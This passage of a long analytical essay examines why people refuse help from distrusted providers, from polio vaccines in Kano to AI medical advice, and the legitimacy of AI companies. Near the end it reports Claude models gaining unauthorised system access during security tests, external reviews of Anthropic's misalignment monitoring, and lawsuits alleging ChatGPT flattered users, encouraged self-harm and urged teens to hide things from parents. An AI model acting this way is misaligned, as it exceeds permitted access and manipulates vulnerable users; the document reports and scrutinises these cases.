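|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in performance | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Trust in performance | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Emotional trust | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Emotional trust | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

Huang and colleagues argue that foreign models face a disadvantage among people who trust their own government, but their figures fit a bonus for the domestic model better than a penalty for the foreign one. People with high trust in the government rated ChatGPT higher than people with low trust did, and rated DeepSeek higher still. If they had seen ChatGPT as a hostile country's product, they should have rated it lower.

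This was a survey, not an experiment, so the two products differed in more than nationality. DeepSeek may handle Chinese better, and people in mainland China need workarounds to reach ChatGPT. Everyone in the sample already used foreign AI, so the survey leaves out people who refuse to use it. The vaccine experiment by Kreps and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence that a country's name alone can put people off, but the effect may not be the same for software.

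People may also suspect a particular model of taking sides. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants discussed a misconception with a model that some of them had been led to see as politically biased. The stronger version of this treatment lowered ratings of the model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and willingness to repeat the exercise by 0.20, but general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10. The suspicion of bias therefore seems to have mostly affected how participants judged that conversation, whereas parents in Nigeria held Pfizer's conduct against other companies' vaccines.

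Doubts about an AI's motives are separate from doubts about its ability, as they are for human providers. In *Can users trust AI doctors?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 224 users of AI doctors in China. Users were more inclined to follow the AI's advice if they thought it was honest, and also if they thought it was competent. Among users who were especially anxious about physical symptoms, competence mattered more and honesty less. The survey cannot establish cause, and it did not include people who avoid AI doctors. It is also unclear whether users were judging the honesty of the AI or of its developer, since a chatbot may mislead patients because of how its developer trained it.

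### Patients, citizens and pupils offered a real service

Some patients have readily accepted AI care when it came with an ordinary appointment. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a pilot in Northern Ontario in which an AI checked patients' eyes at a primary-care clinic. Of the 202 participants, 93.6 per cent completed the screening, and 76 per cent of those who needed a specialist went to see one. The same review cites two trials, ACCESS and RAIDERS, in which immediate results from an AI made people more likely to complete an eye examination and to follow up a referral. The most likely reason is convenience, because patients get an answer without a second trip. But the Ontario figures exclude anyone who declined to join the pilot.

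A service can look much less popular when people have to seek it out. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes an AI tool that its developers advertised on Google and Facebook to 80,137 people in Virginia. Only 1,536 of them, or about 1.9 per cent, used it. Most people who saw the advertisement were probably not depressed, and many may not have read it, so the other 98 per cent should not all be counted as refusals. The developers took the response as evidence of demand. An identical advertisement for a human service would have given some idea of whether AI put people off.

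People do say they would rather not have an AI therapist. In *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?*, 1,629 people gave an AI chatbot an average acceptance score of 2.92 out of 5, just below neutral, and gave remote sessions with a human therapist 3.81. Patients were less keen on the chatbot than the general public was. For many patients, the relationship with another person is part of the treatment, so the two options are not quite the same treatment from different providers.

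Acceptance is higher when AI does a routine job and a doctor remains in charge. A population survey in Germany, *Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots*, found that most adults under 75 were willing to let AI help collect their medical history. They preferred doing this at the surgery to using a chatbot at home. The researchers suggest this was partly because they could not consult a professional at home.

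Trust in the state seems to extend to its software. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and others in which trust in government reduced Chinese people's aversion to chatbots in public services. How much people use these chatbots is a poor measure of whether they accept them, because someone who dislikes a tax office's chatbot may have no other way to get an answer.

It is also possible to make the reverse mistake and blame distrust of AI when pupils ignore an AI tutor for other reasons. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the platform without it. A twelve-year-old who is stuck on a maths problem may prefer to guess, ask a friend or move on, and may not know how to put the difficulty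 into words. The same pupil might ignore a human tutor in a chat window. Offering some pupils a human tutor through the same window would show whether the AI was the obstacle.

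## What the cases share, where they differ and what restored acceptance

Pupils who ignore an AI tutor may not object to AI, and in several other cases it is just as hard to tell how much the provider mattered. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | Offer | Who refused | How sure the benefit was | Evidence that the provider was the reason | Was the distrust warranted? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
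| Northern Nigeria, 2003–04 | Polio drops | State governments, some parents | Very | Moderate: much the same vaccine was acceptable from Indonesia, but other things had changed | Enough to demand tests, not to believe in a sterilisation plot | Kano resumed after almost a year; some parents still refused |
| Pakistan, from 2011 | Childhood vaccines | Some parents | Very | Moderate: recorded vaccination fell more where Islamist parties were stronger | About spying, yes, though the risk to most families was tiny | Partial recovery; refusals continue |
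| Tuskegee and Oakland | Medical care, health checks | Some Black men | High for care; depends on follow-up for checks | Disputed for Tuskegee, strong for Oakland | Towards the Public Health Service, yes; towards every doctor, no | More men accepted checks from Black doctors |
| Western Kenya, from 2015 | About $1,000 in cash | Nearly half of households at first | High | Limited: no other provider offered the same grant | Enough for caution, not for fear of child sacrifice | Refusals fell but did not disappear |
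| Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana | GM maize, health funding | Governments | High for HIV treatment and food | Weak: the terms or the product explain much of it | Partly, given the conditions attached | Zambia signed a revised health deal; Zimbabwe lost its programmes |
| Fluoridation | Fluoride in tap water | Voters, councils, some states | Modest, and smaller than it was | Weak: risk and compulsion explain more | Sometimes | Calgary voted to restore it; Utah and Florida banned it |
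| NHS data platform | Hospital software | Some doctors and patients | Probable, size unknown | Moderate: many critics want another supplier | Irrelevant to the moral objection; partly warranted on data access | Contract runs to 2029, with a new tender |
| AI advice | Medical and other advice | Few refused, but many rated it lower | Depends on the advice | Strong for ratings, weak for choices | Partly | Widespread use despite lower ratings |

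The best evidence on how the provider affects acceptance comes from the cases with the lowest stakes. Researchers could randomise who offered a cholesterol test or whose name appeared above a paragraph of advice, but not who brought polio drops to Kano.

### Patterns and exceptions

The refusals in Kano and Pakistan followed real abuses, and so, if the disputed estimates are right, did many Black men's avoidance of doctors in the United States. In each place, distrust spread to providers who had taken no part in the abuse. But people also refuse where there has been no abuse. Households in Homa Bay had, at worst, a broken promise as grounds for distrust, and Americans voted against fluoride in the 1950s when there had been no scandal over it.

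Distrust seems to do more damage when people cannot check the benefit for themselves, as with vaccines, than when they can, as with a chatbot's arguments. People in Homa Bay could count the cash they were offered, but they feared later consequences that they could not see. Watching others accept the offer safely can take the place of checking, as it did in the Malawian village where people changed their minds about GiveDirectly. *Trust, and distrust, of Ebola Treatment Centers* (Richards, Mokuwa and colleagues, 2019) describes something similar in eastern Sierra Leone. Many people there were suspicious of a new treatment centre, but those directly affected by the disease later viewed it more favourably, partly through contact with its workers.

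Offers also met resistance when they did not match what people most wanted, as in Kano. *Beyond Hesitancy* (Tabassum, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from parents in Karachi in late 2025. The parents felt that the focus on polio overshadowed their children's other health needs, and visits every few weeks had worn them out. But a good match does not guarantee acceptance. Cash was refused even though few things suit a poor household better, and Zimbabwe's government turned down money for treatment that its citizens were already receiving.

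Leaders with something to gain encouraged refusal in Kano and Pakistan and, by one account, in Homa Bay. Their influence depended on their powers, and Kano's governor had much greater powers than Kenya's bishops. No leader was involved when men in Oakland declined a blood test. A self-interested leader can still be right to refuse, as Zambia's government got better terms by holding out.

Refusal does more harm when there is no other provider, but it is not necessarily more common. A good alternative makes refusal easier to justify, as the NHS case showed, so one would expect more people to refuse where alternatives exist.

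### Distrusted providers whose help people accept

Most of these cases are well known because somebody refused, which makes them a poor sample for learning what causes refusal. Suppose 10 of 100 health programmes in places with a history of abuse meet mass refusal, compared with 5 of 100 elsewhere. Someone who studies only the 15 refusals will find a history of abuse in two-thirds of them, but won't learn that 90 per cent of the programmes in places with that history met no mass refusal.

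Acceptance gets much less attention than refusal. Surveys of 15 samples in 10 poorer countries found that about 80 per cent of people were willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine, well above the levels in the United States or Russia, although many people had blamed slow vaccination in poorer countries on hesitancy. Maarten Voors, one of the researchers, describes this work in EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight* and adds that in many rural parts of Sierra Leone, reaching a vaccination centre took about three hours each way and cost $6.50 a trip. When a team brought vaccines to remote villages there in 2022, the vaccination rate rose by about 20 percentage points within three days. Most of those people had evidently been willing to have the vaccine but had no easy way to reach it, whatever they thought of the government.

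People also accept help from providers they dislike. *Factors influencing parental hesitancy toward HPV vaccination in Sub-Saharan Africa* cites a study in Korogocho, Nairobi, in which caretakers who rated health workers' attitudes as poor had almost five times the odds of having vaccinated their children. The researchers suggested that bad treatment made some people hurry to finish the vaccine course. Alternatively, people who visit clinics may simply encounter more rude staff.

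### Making the offer easier or better

A remedy can change how a provider behaves or only how people see the provider. One test is whether the remedy would work just as well for a provider with something to hide, such as the CIA's vaccination team in Abbottabad. If so, it may raise uptake but gives people no protection.

Convenience and money have been tested in the most trials. University of Bristol's *Involving community members alongside healthcare professionals and easier access* describes an analysis of 237 randomised trials of ways to increase vaccination, with nearly 4.4 million participants. Among adults, more opportunities to get vaccinated, help with appointments and payments to cover costs all increased uptake. In underserved communities, financial incentives and reminders also helped. Two-thirds of the trials took place in the United States and none in a low-income country. Most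 were not about people who distrusted the provider, and the measures would also work for a provider who was dishonest.

A trial in Pakistan is more relevant. *Community engagement and integrated health and polio immunisation campaigns in conflict-affected areas* (Habib, Soofi and colleagues, 2017) compared the usual polio campaign with one that added community outreach and camps offering care for mothers and children. A third group also got injected polio vaccine. Coverage with the oral vaccine was 75 per cent under the usual campaign, 82 per cent with outreach and camps, and 84 per cent with the injection as well. The organisers had also recruited religious leaders and local volunteers, according to *A Holistic Strategy of Mother and Child Health Care*, so the trial can't show how much of the higher coverage was due to the better offer and how much to the people who presented it.

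Later camps in Karachi seemed to win over people who had refused vaccinators at the door. *Community acceptance of services and effectiveness of health camps in high-risk areas* (Abbasi, Mehraj and colleagues, 2025) reports that across three rounds, about 69 of 84 such parents had their children vaccinated at the camps. But the survey covered only people who came. Officials had recorded 2,310 refusals in the areas the camps served before the June round, and the June survey included only about 59 parents who had refused at the door. The survey also seems to have counted any vaccine, so some of the parents it counted may still have refused the polio drops.

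A health camp shows that a provider will spend money on what families want, but spies could use it as cover just as easily as a vaccination drive. Removing a harmful term, as Zambia's revised health agreement apparently did, protects recipients more because they no longer have to trust the donor on that point.

### Letting patients hold clinics to account

*Building Resilient Health Systems* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2020) tested whether clinics in Sierra Leone would do better if they had to answer to their patients. The study randomly assigned 85 government clinics to community monitoring, 85 to a competition between clinics, and 84 to a control group.

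Under community monitoring, facilitators showed clinic staff and residents scorecards on topics such as vaccination and child deaths. They met the two groups separately, then brought them together to air complaints and sign an agreement. Staff might promise to treat patients politely, and residents to come sooner when ill. The facilitators returned after one, three and nine months to check progress. In the competition, the best clinic and the most improved clinic in each district won a letter of commendation and a plaque or wall clock. Neither programme gave clinics more staff or medicine.

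By mid-2013, both programmes had raised the use of government clinics by about 6 or 7 per cent, and patients were slightly more satisfied. Only monitoring reduced child deaths. The chance that a household had lost a child under five in the previous six months was 3.9 per cent near the comparison clinics and 2.4 per cent near the monitored ones.

The competition made people think better of their clinics without detectably improving their health. Staff may have become kinder, but higher satisfaction does not prove that the medicine was better. In the journal version, Christensen, Dube and colleagues (2021) take the health gains under monitoring as a sign that the care itself had partly improved. More women in the monitored areas also gave birth in a clinic, about 92 per cent compared with 83, which could have saved some babies even if the care was no better.

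Ebola reached Sierra Leone in May 2014. Many people saw the treatment centres as places of certain death, and some believed that the chlorine ambulance crews sprayed would harm the sick, according to *Responding to fluctuations in public and community trust and health seeking behaviour*. Families hid sick relatives, which helped the virus spread. Christensen and colleagues studied 160 small areas, each with one clinic from the experiment. They estimate that the two programmes together increased reports of possible Ebola cases by 62 per cent. About one in seven reported patients died in the areas with the programmes, compared with one in four in the comparison areas.

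Christensen and colleagues attribute the extra reports to confidence in the clinics, but more reports could also mean more Ebola. Tests confirmed 21 of the 515 reports (4 per cent) in the 54 comparison areas and 248 of the 1,530 reports (16 per cent) in the 106 areas with either programme. Christensen and colleagues say that the confirmed share did not differ, but they averaged it week by week and had to fill in a value whenever an area had no reports, which was about 80 per cent of the time. That method could easily miss a large difference. Ebola spreads in clusters, so a few outbreaks may have hit the programme areas by chance.

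Some evidence supports their explanation. The programme areas were slightly further from the first cases, and there is no sign that officials searched harder for patients there. Reports never confirmed as Ebola by a test were also about a third more common, at 12.1 per area compared with 9.1. People coming forward more readily would produce this pattern, but healthy people would also get tested if there were an outbreak nearby. Greater confidence probably explains some of the extra reports, but 62 per cent may overstate its effect.

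The programmes cost $6,375 per clinic. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each additional report cost $1,084, compared with $38,232 for the emergency care centres that opened during the epidemic, partly to calm fears. But the emergency centres brought in about three times as many extra reports per area, and they cost nothing unless an epidemic comes.

A similar programme achieved much less in Uganda. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, randomised 187 health centres and followed them for 20 months. Treatment and patient satisfaction improved slightly, but people did not use the centres more and child deaths did not fall. Raffler and colleagues also compared six trials of this kind. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant improvement.

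| Place and starting year | Deaths under five per 1,000 births | More pressure from residents | More use of clinics | Better treatment | Fewer child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No |
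| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The programmes seem to work best where health is worst. The same pattern appeared within the later Ugandan trial, where child deaths fell around the centres that had started with the highest rates. With only six trials, other differences between the places could explain the pattern, but it is still a reason not to expect Sierra Leone's results in a country with better health.

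Only one trial found that residents put more pressure on staff, which is how the designers expected monitoring to work. Raffler and colleagues point out that patients had no way to punish a bad nurse. Treatment improved nearly twice as much when local health officials, who did have that power, attended the meetings in Uganda. The officials chose whether to attend, so this is only a hint that accountability depends on someone who can impose penalties.

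Even so, monitoring makes it harder for a provider to hide wrongdoing. If the organizers of a sham vaccination drive had never returned with the second dose, they would have had to explain why at the three-month meeting.

### Changing the provider

The Oakland experiment is the best evidence that a different provider can raise acceptance, though the effect appeared only after the men had met their doctor.

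Replacing a distrusted provider does not improve that provider. Sometimes only the name changes, as with Kano's Indonesian vaccine or AI-written advice labelled as human, and a dishonest provider could change its name just as easily. The NHS tender could achieve more, but only if the new contract changes who can see patients' data and how easily hospitals can leave.

### Trusted messengers

Health agencies often keep the same provider but look for a messenger people will trust more, and the people they want to reach often recommend this too. Twelve of fourteen interview studies in *Determinants of Vaccine Hesitancy among African American and Black Individuals* suggested that community leaders and organisations could help. But people who like a messenger may still not act on the advice.

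In *Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy Using Local Ambassadors*, Islam, Kusnadi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the choice of visitor affected vaccination among 3,254 adults in 279 Indonesian villages who were not vaccinated against COVID-19. Depending on the village, the visitors were volunteer health workers, ordinary residents, or people whom the unvaccinated had named as trusted and credible. Each visitor was supposed to make two half-hour visits. People thought the visitors they had nominated explained the vaccine better, but they were no more likely to get vaccinated. Only about 3.6 per cent of all participants did, according to The Communication Initiative.

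Every group in the trial received visits, so it can't show whether visits work at all. More than 70 per cent of the local population had already had a first dose, which left mainly people who had held out for over a year. The nominated visitors might have done better at the start of the pandemic. They had the same training and pamphlet as the other visitors, so residents who doubted the vaccine heard a familiar message from someone they liked.

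*Effects of engaging communities in decision-making and action* (Oyo-Ita, Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues, 2021) compared four districts of Nigeria's Cross River State where traditional and religious leaders received training with four other districts. The training had no detectable effect on the main outcome, the share of children up to date with their vaccines. But the odds that a child had had at least one vaccine rose about twelvefold, and more children got their measles vaccine on time. The leaders seem to have helped families start vaccination more than finish it. The programme also trained health workers and revived local health committees, so the leaders may not explain all of the improvement. Cross River is in the largely Christian south, and the results may not apply to Kano.

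Weaker studies tend to report more favourable results. *Public health partnerships with faith-based organizations to support vaccination uptake* found that 119 of 167 partnerships reported success, mostly on the basis of interviews, media stories and their own reports. Only 37 had positive quantitative results, and 5 of those came from randomised trials. *Bridging Faith and Health* cites a survey experiment in South Dakota, though answering a survey takes much less commitment than getting vaccinated. In that experiment, messages from religious leaders made people more favourable to COVID-19 vaccination, while messages from political and medical leaders had no significant effect.

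Religious leaders in Bauchi, one of the states that joined the polio boycott, now generally support vaccination. Their support probably helps, but they still hear the rumours about infertility. *Religious leaders' perspectives on childhood immunization in Bauchi State, Nigeria* reports their view that respectful, reliable service makes people more willing to vaccinate.

A messenger's support is evidence about a provider only if the messenger has checked the provider and would speak out if something were wrong. The case of Afridi's staff showed that sincerity is not enough. A mosque leader protects his neighbours if he has inspected the vaccine records and can call off the visits, but not if he only lends the provider his reputation by reading out a prepared text.

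### Information and independent tests

Correcting a false belief does not always change what people do. After the visits in Indonesia, far fewer people gave fear of side effects as their reason for not being vaccinated, yet very few got the vaccine. The Bristol analysis found only some evidence that information on safety and effectiveness increases vaccination among adults. GiveDirectly's campaign in Kenya had no comparison area, so we can't tell from it whether correcting false beliefs changes what people do.

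Providers build trust by disclosing facts they would rather leave out, such as the small risk of paralysis from oral polio vaccine. Repeating that the vaccine is safe does less to build trust, because a dishonest provider could just as easily say the same.

If people doubt the provider's word, they may want someone else to test the product, and it matters who chooses the testers. Suppose a parent thinks a vaccine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that any committee would approve a safe one 99 per cent of the time. If she thinks the government's committee would also approve an unsafe vaccine 90 per cent of the time, its approval should raise her confidence from 50 per cent only to

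0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52.

If she thinks scientists from her own community would approve an unsafe vaccine only 10 per cent of the time, their approval should raise it to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10) ≈ 0.91.

People may trust a test more when they choose who runs it, even if the laboratory work is identical. This could explain why Kano accepted its own delegation's findings, though Kano is only one case and political pressure was also rising. Choosing the testers can't satisfy people who will accept only one answer, as the Supreme Council for Sharia's continued opposition suggests.

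Independent testing protects people only if a bad result has consequences. Kano's delegation could have kept the vaccine out. People have much less reason to trust a provider, whether of vaccines or AI systems, that invites outsiders to test its product but can suppress their findings.

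## The legitimacy of benefits delivered by AI

Some people who build AI also expect refusals. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called this "the opt-out problem" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on how powerful AI could improve health and reduce poverty. He worried that some people would refuse AI's benefits as others refuse vaccines, and that those least able to make good decisions might reject the tools that could help them decide better. They would then fall further behind and could become an underclass.

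Amodei did not think it right to coerce anyone. He suggested improving people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help, and expected the problem to fade because most people eventually adopt new technology when the choice is theirs. He wrote that the technologies that really get held back are those, like nuclear power, where the decision is political.

The wide use of chatbots that people rate below human advisers supports his prediction. His account of who refuses fits the earlier cases less well. In Nigeria the Pfizer story had a clear effect only on mothers with some schooling, and in the 1960s the most educated American towns had the most trouble with fluoridation. A parent also can't find out whether a provider has a hidden purpose by learning more science.

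Several of the essay's examples leave no room for individual choice. Amodei notes that a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, could wipe out disease-carrying mosquitoes through one or a few central actions, which is easier logistically than treating millions of people. But the people who live where the mosquitoes do can't opt out. He also imagines AI systems advising finance ministries, and asks but doesn't answer how governments could come to adopt them while respecting self-determination.

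His later writing puts more weight on the people in charge of AI. In a follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he remained optimistic, but only if AI leaders and governments were candid with people and took the threats more seriously.

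Critics doubt that everyone will share in the gains from AI. Amodei argued in his 2024 essay that markets in rich countries tend to make valuable technologies cheaper. In a critical commentary, North (2025) answered that modern technology was also creating plutocrats quickly, and that some of their companies dominated their industries. Calling opting out a problem is also questionable, because it assumes that people who opt out are worse off. Amish communities decide together which technologies to allow, and most of their members would not say they have fallen behind as a result.

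### Being accepted and having the right

Even if everyone accepted AI's benefits, that would not show that the companies had the right to deliver them. A hospital could quietly use an AI system to decide who has surgery first. Every patient might turn up, but neither the patients nor anyone who represents them would have agreed to how the system ranks people. Conversely, an elected government can have the right to run a tuberculosis programme that half the district avoids.

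How much legitimacy a provider needs depends on what it does. A company needs little more than honesty and a working product to offer an app that people can ignore. It needs much more to decide who gets a scan or to release a gene drive.

### Three accounts of legitimacy

On one view, serving people well is enough to make an authority legitimate. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known version, the service conception of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, an authority has the right to direct someone if following its directions would help her act on reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgement would. For example, a patient already has good reason to get cancer treated early, so following an AI system serves her if it detects cancer far more reliably than she can.

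Raz held that an authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Software that picked better husbands than women pick for themselves would still have no authority over whom they marry. In a 2006 essay he added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they could benefit from following it only by luck. A provider that conceals itself would fail this test however good its service was.

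Raz was writing about binding directions, and a diagnosis is normally only advice. His account becomes relevant when an AI's output starts to bind people, for example when an insurer won't pay for a treatment that the AI advised against. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that doing better by following someone's instructions gives a person a reason to follow them, but doesn't give whoever issued them a right to be obeyed. This seems correct for companies. If a firm's AI were always right about diet, people would have reason to consider its advice, but the firm would have no right to dictate what they eat.

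A second view is that legitimacy requires consent, or democratic control where people cannot each decide separately. A patient can consent to a scan, but she can't choose her hospital's computer system by herself, so someone answerable to the public should choose it. Scott Hershovitz argued against Raz in 2003 that the legitimacy of a democratic government depends on how it makes decisions as well as on how good those decisions are.

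However, consent is often weaker than it appears. People tick boxes without reading the terms, and a majority can vote to add something to everyone's water. The cases of refused aid also showed that a government may turn down help that many of its citizens would have accepted.

A third view holds that others should respect a refusal even when it is a mistake. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do anything, though it is a good reason to argue with him. English law takes a similar position on medical decisions. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat an adult as incapable of deciding merely because the decision is unwise.

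Respecting refusal can become an excuse for neglect. A company that misused patients' records could say that patients who now avoid it have made their choice, and do nothing more. It should not force them to come back, but it still owes them an effort to fix whatever drove them away.

### An accurate service from a distrusted company

Suppose a company that once sold patients' data now offers a free AI service that checks medical images for a disease. The service finds 95% of cases, while local doctors find 85%. If 20 in every 1,000 people tested have the disease, the service finds 19 of them and the doctors find 17. Leaving false alarms aside, choosing the doctors over the service means missing two more cases per 1,000 people tested. If there is no doctor, refusing the service means missing all 19 cases it would have found.

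The table applies each view to three patients who might refuse the service, or whose parents might.

| | Adult with a suspicious mole | Child with a possible eye tumour | Adult who may have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving people well | The company may offer the service, but she decides if this is a matter for her own judgement | A court may order a test if that serves the child better than the parents' judgement | A health authority may require a test if that protects people better |
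| Consent or democratic control | Nobody may test her without her consent | The parents consent for the child, within limits set by law | A legislature may authorise compulsory tests |
| Respect for refusal | Her refusal is final, even if foolish | The parents' refusal counts for less, because the child bears the harm | Refusal counts, but danger to others can outweigh it |

The three views support the same answer about the mole for different reasons, but Raz's gives it the weakest support because his condition does not specify which matters people should decide for themselves. Someone who thinks a correct diagnosis matters more than choosing who makes it could use his theory to justify a good deal of pressure.

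Doctors can usually cure the most common eye cancer of early childhood if they find it in time, but it can blind or kill a child if they don't. That is a strong reason to insist that the child be tested, but not that this company do the test. If a hospital specialist can see the child tomorrow, the parents can refuse the company with little risk to the child. If nobody else can do the test in time, a court could reasonably order the scan and also order the company to delete the image afterwards. Deleting the image matters because the parents' fear about data has some basis, and the child should be protected from that risk too.

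The two extra people whose tuberculosis doctors miss may infect others, so a health ministry has some reason to prefer the more accurate service. But it could also ask the doctors to test twice. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. A public health board had required the vaccination under state law. The vaccine's maker could not have required it, however good the vaccine was, and an AI company can't acquire that power by being accurate.

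### Whether distrust of AI companies is warranted

Patients offered such a service by a real company would want to know whether to believe its assurances. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed several of these reports. METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

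The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

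Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that none of their conclusions changed before publication. Letting critics publish a review it could have blocked is some evidence of Anthropic's good faith, but weaker evidence about what the company would do with a review that found serious danger.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything itself, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In November METR published two reports based on this access. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models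 might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Under the new terms, METR could at least disclose the removal and describe the kinds of evidence involved. METR now sees more than before, but the public has to take more of its conclusions on trust.

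Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Social ties don't make a finding false, and METR's criticisms suggest some independence. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

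Anthropic's conduct gives reasons for both trust and distrust. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these, and a similar incident in British government tests, partly to "motivated reasoning" by the models and to their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But the company also sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, blaming a misconfigured test and not the models' goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that includes the letter.

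Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter better, and wrote that "something would be wrong" if a company of its size did not face harsh criticism. In reply, he listed safety measures that had lost the company money or political support, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and backing for SB 53, a California AI law. Such measures are better evidence of motives than statements are, because a company that cared only about looking safe would be less likely to accept those losses.

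A more serious problem on Calvin's list is that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. There may be good reasons for both changes, but rules that a company can revise by itself offer outsiders limited protection.

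Eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws on 14 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Florida had sued in June, claiming that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

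OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It wants rules for the whole industry, not just one company. In its answer to Florida, it also said that it gives users the more protective version when it is unsure of their age (Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026)).

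The company also points out that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This does little to answer the allegations, which concern vulnerable users. If 95 per cent of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on it and 5 per cent spent 100, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

These are allegations, and attorneys general are politicians as well as lawyers. Seven of the eight who sued in October are Republicans. But courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT, whereas METR can only recommend such changes to the companies it reviews.

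The reviews and lawsuits give people good reason to distrust a company's unsupported claims about safety, and give parents reason to be careful about children's long private conversations with chatbots. They do not measure how accurately an AI system reads a scan, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that every diagnosis from these companies' models is wrong, or to avoid a hospital's scanning software because an unrelated firm is in court.

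### Ways to overcome refusal

The company with the scanning service could avoid refusal by hiding. A hospital might present the AI's readings as a doctor's, and the experiments with labels suggest that some patients would rate them more highly. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients accept the service under an honest description, 70 per cent accept it when the hospital hides the AI, and acceptance falls to 40 per cent if the truth comes out. With q as the probability of exposure, hiding produces more acceptance on average only if

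70(1 − q) + 40q > 60,

which means that q must be below one-third. The calculation also leaves out honest hospitals, which could lose patients after someone else's deception, as honest vaccinators did in Pakistan.

Even if there were no risk of being found out, the hospital would be wrong to hide the company's role and the use of AI, because some patients object to one or the other and would lose the chance to act on their objection. It should tell patients, in a calm sentence rather than a warning banner, when AI shapes a diagnosis or when their scans go to a company they might reasonably want to avoid. It doesn't have to announce every piece of software it uses, and few patients care which program books their appointments.

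Asking a trusted family doctor to recommend the service is more defensible, under much the same conditions that apply to a mosque leader who vouches for a vaccine. The doctor should have seen the service's error rates and be free to stop referring patients to it. She should also tell patients about any payment she receives.

Amodei's suggestion that AI itself could help persuade people has some experimental support, since chatbots can change people's minds with facts even when people know they are talking to an AI. A chatbot could explain what a scan shows and point to sources that the patient can check. It could do little to show that its maker keeps scans private, because a dishonest company's chatbot would make the same case just as fluently. The states' complaint about ChatGPT's agreeableness is another reason to have someone else address privacy. The chatbot should also accept a refusal,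 because software can keep asking at no cost to its owner, and the repeated polio visits in Karachi wore parents out.

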